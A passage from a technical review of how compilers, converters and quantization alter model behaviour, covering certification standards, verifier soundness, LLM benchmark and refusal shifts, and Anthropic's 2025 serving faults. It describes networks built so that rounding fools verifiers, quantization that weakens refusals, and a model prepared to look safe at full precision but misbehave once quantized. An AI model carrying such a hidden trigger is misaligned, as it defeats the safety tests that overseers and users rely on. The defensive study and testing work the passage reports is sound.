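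Li and colleagues describe a bug that is harder to catch. A small model was supposed to return the next number from a list each time it ran, giving 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler had reused an outdated version of its own output. A back-to-back test that ran the model once would have passed. Li and colleagues also tried five existing fuzzers on 77 known silent bugs. Together, the fuzzers found 26, but none of the 15 that arose while the compiler was working out the network's operations. The researchers then built a tool based on the patterns they had seen and found 23 new silent bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

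Such bugs have affected large projects. Li and colleagues describe one that kept the language model OLMo from converging in training, and a compiler fault was one of the causes of Claude's degraded answers in 2025.

### Decisions that change while accuracy stays the same

Even a converter with no bugs can change a model's answers. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a sentence-sentiment model using the documented settings of ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and NVIDIA's TensorRT, and compared every answer with PyTorch's.

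The 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic changed no answer on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of changed answers for an image model could still be 0.04%. TensorRT is not strict by default, because it lets the GPU round the inputs of matrix multiplications to a shorter format, TF32. This changed nine answers of one classifier. A team that uses the default can therefore wrongly believe that its deployed model uses strict 32-bit arithmetic throughout.

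Converting the classifiers MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet to 8-bit integers lowered their accuracy by between 2.6 and 84 percentage points, which any accuracy test would catch. Four conversions of the other two classifiers kept accuracy within one point of the original but still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of the answers. ONNX Runtime's version of ResNet-50, for example, corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and made 114 new ones, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. Roughly another hundred answers changed from one wrong label to another.

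By the standard of Valot and colleagues, this conversion would pass an accuracy limit that had 0.15 points to spare, although it changes one answer in 25. Whether that matters depends on the use. Someone who has studied how the original model fails and written procedures to handle those failures would have to start again.

The sample used to set the ranges also had a large effect. Rane built the ResNet-50 version twice with the same tool and settings but different sets of 256 calibration images, and the two builds disagreed on 3.4% of the test images. Evidence about a converter is therefore weak evidence about a particular file it produces.

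When a conversion preserved accuracy, most of the answers it changed had been near-ties between the original model's top two choices. Rane used this to design a check. Before any conversion, he chose the 200 training inputs with the smallest gap between the model's top two answers. He then flagged any conversion that changed the answer to at least one of them. The check caught all 46 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of the test answers and flagged none of the 35 exact ones. With 200 random inputs, it would have missed four of the 46. The check suits rounding, which tends to change near-ties, but it could miss a bug that corrupts confident answers to a rare kind of input.

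### One operator, from a loose definition to fixed loops

Another response is to leave the tools less room for interpretation. ONNX underspecifies some operations. According to its security documentation, a validated model may also contain operations that break the specification, and loading a model doesn't run the semantic check.

The SONNX working group is writing a restricted profile of ONNX for safety-related systems. *SONNX*, the abstract of a 2026 talk at the DATE conference by Eric Jenn of the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, starts from the requirement that an executable preserve the model's intended meaning. The group describes each operator in words, mathematics and examples, and states every restriction explicitly. It then derives a formal specification for Why3, a tool for proving programs correct.

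Convolution, the main operation in many image networks, shows how much there is to pin down. It slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. In one dimension, take the input 1, 2, 3, 4 and the kernel 1, 0, 2, and move the kernel two places at a time. The second window runs off the end, so the software has to add a zero somewhere:

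| Interpretation | Padded input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero at the end | 1, 2, 3, 4, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Zero at the start | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 10 |
| Zero at the end, kernel reversed | 1, 2, 3, 4, 0 | 5, 6 |

ONNX has a named automatic mode for each of the first two. A restrictive profile can forbid the automatic modes and require a number for the padding on every side. The third follows the textbook definition of convolution, which reverses the kernel. Machine learning frameworks normally don't reverse it, although they also call the operation convolution.

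Gauffriau and colleagues give such a description of LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten characters. Its first convolution applies six kernels of 5 × 5 weights to an image of 32 × 32 pixels, with no padding and a step of one pixel. In exact arithmetic, the output of kernel m at row i and column j is

y[m][i][j] = b[m] + Σᵤ Σᵥ w[m][u][v] · x[i + u][j + v]

where b[m] is a constant called the bias, and u and v run from 0 to 4. This settles what the layer means but not the order in which a computer adds the 26 terms, and so not the rounding.

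A program with fixed loops removes the choice:

```c
for (m = 0; m < 6; m++)
  for (i = 0; i < 28; i++)
    for (j = 0; j < 28; j++) {
      sum = b[m];
      for (u = 0; u < 5; u++)
        for (v = 0; v < 5; v++)
          sum = sum + w[m][u][v] * x[i + u][j + v];
      y[m][i][j] = sum;
    }
```

The bias now comes first, followed by the kernel row by row. ACETONE, one of the generators that Valot and colleagues used for their loads model, produces simple C code in this style. Gauffriau and colleagues want people to be able to trace generated code back to the exported model, and a reviewer can match each line of the code above to the formula. They also want all memory and the order of operations fixed in advance so that engineers can calculate the program's longest possible running time, and every loop above runs a known number of times.

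The compiler can still fuse the multiplication and addition in the innermost line of the C code. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* reports that four of five 32-bit builds matched the trained model bit for bit. The fifth used fused instructions, and the same compiler produced a match once the team switched on a strict setting that forbids them. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning, also produced a match, even when it optimised for speed.

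### What the restrictions cost

Fast libraries gain much of their speed by changing exactly what these loops fix. Take a kernel with three weights g₀, g₁, g₂ and four neighbouring inputs d₀ to d₃. Computing two outputs directly takes six multiplications. Winograd's method takes four:

m₁ = (d₀ − d₂) · g₀

m₂ = (d₁ + d₂) · (g₀ + g₁ + g₂) / 2

m₃ = (d₂ − d₁) · (g₀ − g₁ + g₂) / 2

m₄ = (d₁ − d₃) · g₂

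The outputs are m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and m₂ − m₃ − m₄. The library computes the factors that contain only weights before run time. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the same method reduces 36 multiplications to 16. The results are identical in exact arithmetic, but the intermediate values differ, and so does the rounding. A profile that prescribes the loops therefore rules out this method.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* argues that SONNX's rigid definitions prevent optimisation for particular hardware and make programs significantly slower, though it gives no measurements. It adds that SONNX would need qualified tools to read and write it, and that the machine learning community hasn't widely adopted it. Nicolas Valot, the lead author, also co-wrote the SONNX group's 2026 paper.

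The restrictions also affect which networks an engineer can use. ACETONE couldn't handle the weight estimator's LSTM layers. ONNX also keeps changing. Jajal and colleagues counted 149 added and 217 updated operators over its first 18 versions, so a profile has to freeze a small part of the standard. In the follow-up, the helicopter team changed the network to suit the implementation, replacing two of the functions in the LSTM cell with one that clips values to the range 0 to 1. This avoids computing exponentials and keeps every intermediate value within known limits, but the team may have to train the model further to recover the accuracy lost by changing the function.

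The loss of speed hardly matters for the weight estimator, because the processor has spare time. A camera network that has to process many large images a second on a GPU would be a much harder case.

### How the car industry rates a tool

Car makers use more GPUs than helicopter makers do, and their standard gives them more ways to justify a complicated tool. Under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, a developer rates each use of a tool on two scales. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor hide one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection runs from TD1, for high confidence that the developer's process would prevent or catch the malfunction, to TD3, for low confidence. Together they give the tool confidence level, or TCL:

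| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the developer can point to successful earlier use, assess how the vendor developed the tool, test the tool, or use one that the vendor developed under a safety standard. The standard favours the last two when a product failure would be most dangerous.

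ISO 26262 numbers its levels in the opposite direction to aviation, where TQL-1 is the strictest. More importantly, DO-178C gives credit for later checks only if they fully verify the tool's output, whereas ISO 26262 lets the developer argue that the whole process would probably catch a fault. With a good enough argument, even a converter for a braking system can be classified as TCL1, the least strict level.

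This makes the claim of high confidence important, and Rane's results help to judge it. An accuracy test would have caught the broken 8-bit conversions but not the ones that changed 4% of the answers. A team that tested only accuracy could hardly claim TD1 if individual decisions matter. Comparing decisions on near-ties would strengthen its case, and running the compiled model repeatedly would check for bugs like the one that stuck at 5.

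NVIDIA's TensorRT shows how a vendor can certify part of such a chain. TensorRT's builder takes a trained network, merges operations, tries different kernels and writes an engine, a file for a particular type of GPU. The runtime loads the engine in the car and executes it. NVIDIA's safety certification covers the runtime. To use the certified runtime, a developer has to build the engine under a special safety setting, which NVIDIA offers only for its Drive vehicle computers and a limited list of layers and number formats.

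The certificate therefore supports only the claim that the runtime executes an accepted engine as specified, on the platform and under the conditions of use that the certificate names. It doesn't establish that the builder translated the network correctly, that the 8-bit version gives the same answers as the original, or that the network recognises pedestrians. In Rane's tests, which used the ordinary version of TensorRT, an 8-bit EfficientNet gave a different answer from the original on 98% of the images. A certified runtime wouldn't have fixed this, because it would have executed the same bad numbers. The car maker still has to rate the builder as a tool, and because the builder's output goes into the vehicle, only good tests of the finished engine can keep the builder at TCL1.

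### A proof about the wrong arithmetic

These tests cover only a sample of inputs, so some researchers try to prove that a network behaves well on every input in a region. They often try to prove robustness, meaning that no small change to the input can change the label. A program called a verifier searches for such a proof, and many verifiers treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers.

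The bird detector is small enough to verify by hand. Subtracting its bird score from its aircraft score gives the margin 1.020 · x₁ − 0.462 · x₂, which is 0.0036 for the object at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.2. If each measurement may be off by up to r, the worst case lowers x₁ and raises x₂, and the margin becomes

0.0036 − 1.482 · r

For r = 0.002 this is about 0.0006, which is still positive, so the label "aircraft" is proved for every input in that square. But the proof does not apply to the 8-bit version, which calls the object a bird even when both measurements are exact.

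With 32-bit numbers the gap is much smaller. As with the error margins for classifiers, the proof still holds despite rounding if the worst-case margin is more than twice the largest rounding error in a score. The margin easily meets this condition at r = 0.002. At r = 0.002429 it is only 0.0000002, about the size of the rounding errors, but a verifier that works with real numbers would still report the label as safe.

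Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such cases deliberately. They scaled an image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove that its label was robust, then searched the permitted changes for one where the program's rounding changed the label. For a second verifier, they constructed a network that made it produce a wrong result. An ordinary photograph would rarely be so close to the limit of what the verifier can prove, so the problem is mainly a concern where someone might attack the system.

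A verifier can allow for rounding in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true real-number result always lies between them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this theoretical soundness and argue that it isn't enough. Users need practical soundness, where the bounds contain whatever the deployed program computes.

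A verifier and the deployed product can get different results from the same sum, such as 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. A verifier that uses 64-bit numbers gets exactly 1 without rounding, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1. A 32-bit program that adds from left to right gets 0. If a later layer multiplies this value by a large weight, the network behaves one way in the verifier and another in the product. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends in this way on the order and precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

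Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a switch. The attacker must control the weights, so the attack matters mainly to users who verify a network they got from somebody else.

### Proofs that cover the deployed program

One repair is to add an allowance for every order in which the program might add its numbers. For a sum of n products in floating-point arithmetic, a standard bound is

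|computed − exact| ≤ γ · Σ |wᵢ · xᵢ|, with γ = n · u / (1 − n · u)

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. The bound holds for any order, with or without fused instructions, provided that no value becomes too large or too small for the format. In the example above, n is 3 and the absolute values add up to about 33.5 million, so the allowance is about 6. The verifier could conclude only that the sum is between −5 and 7. That range includes the program's result of 0, so the verifier no longer misses the switch.

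The allowance is often far too large. For a neuron that adds 1,000 products whose magnitudes sum to 10, the bound allows an error of 0.0006, but the actual error would normally be much smaller. The allowances also accumulate from layer to layer, so in a deep network the total may exceed the margin that the verifier is trying to prove. A tight bound over all possible orders of addition would take much more computation, and Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute.

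The bound also assumes that the verifier uses the same precision as the deployed program. If TensorRT's default setting rounds the inputs to TF32, their rounding error is up to 8,192 times as large as in FP32. The bound doesn't cover Winograd's method, which adds up different products. Besides helping with traceability, fixed loops give the program a single order of operations, so the verifier has to cover only that one.

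A verifier can also check the quantized network directly. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless a value overflows, so the verifier can describe the 8-bit program exactly, bit by bit. This is difficult for large networks. In 2021 Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to make it harder than the same problem for real-valued networks. The image classifier in their experiments had 96 hidden neurons. Jia and Rinard had more success with networks whose weights and intermediate values are a single bit each. They exactly verified convolutional networks of this kind that classify images of 32 × 32 pixels.

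Verifiers that assume exact real-number arithmetic can handle much larger networks than those that account for rounding. The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though it allowed only tightly restricted changes to the image. The networks with the strongest guarantees about the deployed program are therefore much smaller than those in ordinary use.

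The helicopter weight estimator is closer to the size exact methods can handle, but its developers did not prove a bound on its rounding error. Instead, they required the estimate, which ranges from 0 to 1, to change by less than 0.001 when every input shifts by the smallest representable step. This requirement applies to all possible inputs, but the team checked it on samples. Both the 32-bit and the 16-bit integer versions met it with 99% statistical confidence. That is good evidence for ordinary flights and weaker evidence for a rare combination of sensor values.

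## Language models after quantization

The helicopter team could calculate the difference between two estimates of the same weight. A language model outputs text, and one different token early in a reply can change everything after it. Developers therefore usually compare a quantized model with the original on benchmarks, and the result depends on what the benchmarks measure. Average scores for general ability mostly stay close to the original's after 8-bit rounding or careful 4-bit rounding. However, individual answers often change, and the model can become more or less likely to refuse harmful requests.

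### What engineers round, and why activations are hard

A language model multiplies its weights by activations, the intermediate results it computes from the input. It also caches two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every past token to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Engineers can round the weights, the activations or the cached keys and values. W4A16 is shorthand for 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The unquantized baseline is normally BF16, the 16-bit format that did badly on the helicopter models.

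Rounding only the weights mainly saves memory. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a review of published results for mid-size models, gives the example of a 14-billion-weight model shrinking from about 28 GB to about 10 GB at 4 bits. Smaller weights also speed up replies to a single user, because a chip serving one user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Rounding the activations as well lets the chip multiply short numbers directly, which helps more when a server handles many requests at once. The cache grows with every token, so rounding it helps most with long texts.

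Five formats are common. INT8 and INT4 are evenly spaced integers with a scale, as in the bird detector. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point number, usually with four significant binary digits. MXFP4 and NVFP4 are 4-bit floating-point formats that can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so they depend heavily on a scale shared by a small block of neighbouring numbers. According to *CertiSum* (2026), MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 with a power-of-two scale and takes an average of 4.25 bits per value, including the scale. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, with a finer scale for each block and another scale for the whole array, according to *ReQAT* (2026). It takes about 4.5 bits per value.

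NVFP4's finer scale lets it store some values more accurately than MXFP4. MXFP4 has to store a 7 as either 6 or 8, because every permitted scale is a power of two. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.125 and store the 7 as 6 · 1.125 = 6.75. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found that existing models lost about 10% of their accuracy when converted to MXFP4. Better conversion can recover most of this loss. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) describes two changes that reduced the accuracy gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 from 10% to less than 1% on average.

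Activations are harder to round than weights because a few of them can be up to 100 times larger than the average. These outliers set the scale for everything that shares it. Suppose four activations share one scale, and the last is an outlier (the values are made up):

| Activation | Read back from INT8 | Read back from FP8 | Read back from INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.94 | −0.80 | 0 |
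| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

When values of 0.3, 0.5 and an outlier of 60 share one scale, the step between neighbouring INT8 values is 60 / 127, or about 0.47, so 0.3 and 0.5 round to the same number. In INT4 the step is 60 / 7, or about 8.6, and every value except the outlier rounds to zero. FP8 preserves the small values better because its steps are smaller near zero.

One remedy, SmoothQuant, moves part of the problem to the weights. If the largest activation is 60 and it is multiplied by a weight of 0.02, engineers can divide the activation by 10 and multiply the weight by 10. The product is still 1.2, but the activation is now only 6. Another remedy is to use a separate scale for each small block of numbers, so that an outlier reduces precision only in its own block.

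### General ability, long reasoning and long texts

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on three sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. They tested versions with both weights and activations rounded to 8 bits, and versions with only the weights rounded to 4 bits. The first two sets of benchmarks in the table cover school and exam questions, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine facts in texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

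| Weights in the model | Benchmark | BF16 | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Easier set | 74.1 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| 8 billion | Harder set | 27.6 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| 8 billion | RULER | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| 70 billion | Easier set | 84.4 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| 70 billion | Harder set | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| 70 billion | RULER | 83.3 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
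| 405 billion | Easier set | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| 405 billion | Harder set | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

No average score fell by more than 1.7 points. The harder set is the fairer test, because Kurtić and colleagues tuned their quantization settings on the easier one. The results depend heavily on this tuning. For the 405-billion-parameter model in INT8, an earlier study had reported a loss of 10 points on the harder set, while Kurtić's group measured a loss of less than one.

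Newer evidence is similar. For models with 9 to 20 billion weights, *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* reports losses of at most 0.77 points for 8-bit formats and 0.43 to 1.43 points for INT4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. INT4 can lower scores by about 4 points on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found most 8-bit results within 2.5% of the original, but large losses with several 4-bit tools. There are a few exceptions among 8-bit models. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) found no harm from FP8 in Alibaba's Qwen3 models on office-type agent tasks, but Meta's own FP8 version of Llama 4 Maverick did worse than the original.

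Long reasoning is a harder test, because a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it answers, and each one depends on those before it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on mathematics, science and programming. These are some of the results for a 32-billion Qwen model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1:

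| Version | Average of five benchmarks | AIME (competition mathematics) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 74.5 | 61.7 | 94.4 |
| Weights, activations and cache in INT8 | 74.5 | 62.5 | 94.2 |
| Weights, activations and cache in INT4 | 72.2 | 57.5 | 94.4 |
| Weights, activations and cache in MXFP4 | 62.3 | 35.8 | 93.3 |

A team that tested the MXFP4 version only on easy mathematics would have measured a loss of about one point and missed a 26-point loss on the competition problems. The INT4 version did better partly because it used a more elaborate method, FlatQuant. Smaller differences need some caution, because a model's score typically varied by 5 to 7 points between runs when Kurtić and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 30 competition problems.

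The quantization method can matter more than the number of bits. In the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, Liu and colleagues rounded only the key-value cache to 4 bits. One method lowered the average score from 63.3 to 61.6, while the other lowered it to 6.3 because it couldn't handle the huge outliers in this model's keys and values.

A quantized model might also need more tokens to reach the same answer, which would cancel some of the savings. Liu and colleagues saw longer outputs only with aggressive rounding. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a 7-billion-parameter model, whose outputs were 3% to 7% longer with 4-bit weights and 22% longer with 3-bit weights.

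The evidence on long texts conflicts. Kurtić and colleagues found almost no loss on RULER, but Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, found large losses. They tested five Llama and Qwen models on 9,700 examples, some of which required finding a fact in a text of 128,000 tokens. With the two 8-bit methods, the models lost less than one point on average. With the 4-bit methods, they lost 1.8 points under AWQ, 2.7 under GPTQ and 6.9 under NF4, a format with unevenly spaced values that is the default 4-bit choice in some popular libraries. On a multilingual retrieval test, NF4 lowered the score of Llama 3.1 70B by 59 points but raised that of Qwen 2.5 72B by 0.6.

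Both findings can be right, because Kurtić and colleagues tuned GPTQ carefully and tested no NF4 models. They also averaged over texts from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, which could hide losses on the long ones. Losses depend on language too. NF4 lowered scores by 14 points in widely used languages other than English, while 4-bit methods lowered them by at most 4.6 points in English. A good English score on short texts is therefore weak evidence of how well a quantized model will handle a long document in German.

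### Answers that change while accuracy stays level

All these scores are averages, and as with Rane's image classifiers, an average can stay nearly the same while individual answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) use the term "flip" for an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy moved by no more than about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

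Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. After quantization, 5% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong answers change. These rates are close to those that Dutta and colleagues measured for 4-bit models. The model loses 5% of 600, or 30 right answers. It also changes 15% of 400, or 60 wrong answers, and half of these happen to become right:

| | Quantized model right | Quantized model wrong | Total |
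|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Original wrong | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 60% before and after quantization, although 60 answers changed between right and wrong. Another 30 of the 370 answers in the last column changed from one wrong option to another, so the two models disagree on 90 questions. A company that has tested its prompts on the original model would have to test them again on the quantized copy.

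Gains can match losses even though a question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average gap was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding mostly changes answers when the top two options are nearly tied, so wrong answers change more often. When they do, the right option is often the runner-up. The balance is only approximate, and accuracy would have dropped by one point if a third of the 60 changed answers had become right instead of half.

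Equal accuracy does not guarantee that two models answer the same questions correctly. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove that if two models both have accuracy a, the share of questions that both answer correctly can be anywhere from 2a − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to a. If each model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, they could have as few as 200 correct answers in common. The measured overlap is much higher than this minimum. They also report a flip rate of 31.8% for one model, but this is too high because it includes questions that both versions got wrong.

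In free text, the equivalent of a changed answer is a change in the most likely next token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this in 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models. The best guide was total variation, which compares the probabilities p and q that the original and the copy give to every possible next token v:

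TV = ½ · Σᵥ |p(v) − q(v)|

The share of most likely tokens that changed was close to the average total variation distance (TV), with a median ratio of 1.05. At an average TV of 0.03, about 3% of the most likely tokens will change. Reports on quantized models usually give the KL divergence instead. It is less useful for comparisons because, for small errors, the number of changed tokens grows with the square root of the KL divergence, and the conversion factor varied fourfold between models and types of text.

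### Refusals, truthfulness and why the studies disagree

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a quantized copy may not keep this behaviour. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the measured quality of ordinary text held steady or improved. Seven of the nine used the 4-bit methods AWQ or GPTQ. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for llama.cpp (a program that runs models on laptops and phones), never changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points.

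*Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization method it tested made Llama 2 7B Chat less safe. In *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded more often after quantization, especially when both weights and activations were quantized to 4 bits.

But some properties change little after quantization, and some improve. Kurtić and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In INT4, the smallest model's score fell from 54.5 to 52.8, and the largest model's stayed at 65.3. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) found that 4-bit models kept the original's internal distinction between true and false statements, though prompts that encouraged deception could still produce false answers. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that quantization made models more robust to altered letters and words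 in the input.

The number of bits explains part of the disagreement. Formats with 2 or 3 bits do more damage than 4-bit formats, and 8-bit formats rarely cause detectable damage. Results vary widely among 4-bit formats. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found no single method that was safest at 4 bits.

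Calibration data is a likely reason that two files labelled "AWQ, 4-bit" can behave differently. GPTQ and AWQ run sample text through the model and choose the rounded weights so that the results on that text change as little as possible. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that this objective contains no information about behaviour. If the sample is all encyclopedia articles, the objective barely penalizes an error that weakens refusals but hardly changes the results on those articles.

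Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested a further explanation, that any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. The study covers three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and 4-bit rounding affected each differently:

- Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often when the tester had already written the first few words. The rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to an automated judge, and by more according to human labels.
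- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It had not simply become safer, because it also refused more harmless requests in the same style.
- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors of all the weights in the first two models, or replaced them with random noise of the same size. The effects averaged close to zero. Adding the real error with its sign reversed moved the estimate in the opposite direction, and doubling the error made the effect larger. The change in behaviour therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs from one build to the next. Half of the real error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant, although the usual measure of how well the model predicts text barely changed.

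Kaya and Kadadekar both tested Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ and GPTQ and got conflicting results. Kadadekar measured a drop in refusals of 21 to 23 points. Kaya found no significant change with AWQ, while GPTQ lowered compliance by 5.2 points, a change in the opposite direction. The results could both be right, because Kadadekar used plain harmful requests, Kaya used jailbreaks, and they tested different builds. Both found that Q4_K_M changed this model little. Its extra bits don't fully explain this, because another format with the same 5 bits per weight did change Qwen2.5-3B.

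Random changes can also be mistaken for an effect of quantization. Kaya's 8-bit copies had about the same overall rates as the original models, but the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. A study that counts changed verdicts will therefore report a problem that comparing overall rates would miss. Nearly all this evidence comes from small models and automated judges, so it provides little information about how often refusals shift in the largest models.

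A model can also be prepared to look safe at full precision but misbehave once quantized. This is another reason to run safety tests on the quantized copy.

### Training in the deployment format

Developers can avoid two versions by including the rounding in training. In quantization-aware training, the framework keeps a precise copy of each weight but rounds it before every forward pass, so the loss measures the errors of the rounded model. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, which would stop the model from learning, so the framework calculates the gradient as if there were no rounding and uses it to update the precise copy. Without that copy, most updates would be too small to change a rounded weight, as in the bfloat16 run that Plumbline examined. After training, the developer releases only the rounded weights.

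If engineers had trained the bird detector this way, the object whose classification changed from "aircraft" to "bird" would have counted as an error during training, and training would have adjusted the weights to correct it.

Several open-weight models come in such a format. They are made up largely of experts, and *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes which parts their developers rounded:

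| Model | Experts | Other parts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | MXFP4 | Attention, embeddings, output layer and the router that selects experts stay at higher precision |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | INT4, in groups of 32 | The same four parts stay in BF16, along with the layers and experts that every token passes through |
| DeepSeek's 2026 4-bit release | FP4 | Mostly FP8 |

OpenAI rounded the experts' weights to MXFP4 during the last stage of training and ran its published evaluations on the rounded weights. Moonshot AI likewise published Kimi K2 Thinking's benchmark scores for the INT4 version. In Liu and colleagues' MXFP4 test, by contrast, the model had never trained with the rounding, and the activations and cache were also 4-bit.

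Rounding weights during training moves that step from the second V of the W-shaped life cycle to the first. The developer verifies the same rounded weights it releases, so there are no flips between the tested and released models, and nobody has to argue that a score or refusal rate carries over from a more precise original. A developer gets the same assurance by rounding after training and then repeating every test on the result. Training with the rounding mainly gives the model a chance to recover lost ability. It doesn't guarantee that refusals will hold, so the safety tests are still necessary.

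The rest of the implementation can still differ. A chip without MXFP4 arithmetic can expand the weights to BF16, normally without error because BF16 can represent the format's few digits and power-of-two scales. But the kernels may then add the products in a different order. The company that serves the model also chooses the precision of the activations and the cache, and it may round the weights again to save memory. Customers can't easily detect this second rounding. Any of these choices produces a version that the developer didn't test.

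## The serving faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025

The company that runs a language model can also change the model's answers by accident, without changing the weights. In August and September 2025, three faults in the serving system made Claude's answers worse for several weeks, and none of them involved the weights. In April 2024, some users had complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its release. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, replied that he could see no way for this to happen, and said that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024).

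By then the servers differed. Anthropic offered Claude through its own API (the interface that other programs call), Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It ran the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each platform needed its own optimisations. The company aimed to give users the same quality on every platform. On 17 September 2025 it explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) how it had missed that aim.

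| | Routing error | Stray characters | Lost tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Wrong configuration of TPU servers | Compiler bug on TPUs |
| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Fix or rollback | From 4 September | By 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |
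| Published share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | None | None |

### Wrong servers and wrong settings

In August 2025 Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. Companies often separate short requests from long ones, because a server that reserves memory for the longest possible text can handle fewer requests at a time. *Token-Budget-Aware Pool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Inference* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that configuring every server for the worst case wastes four to eight times the capacity on short requests, which make up 80% to 95% of traffic.

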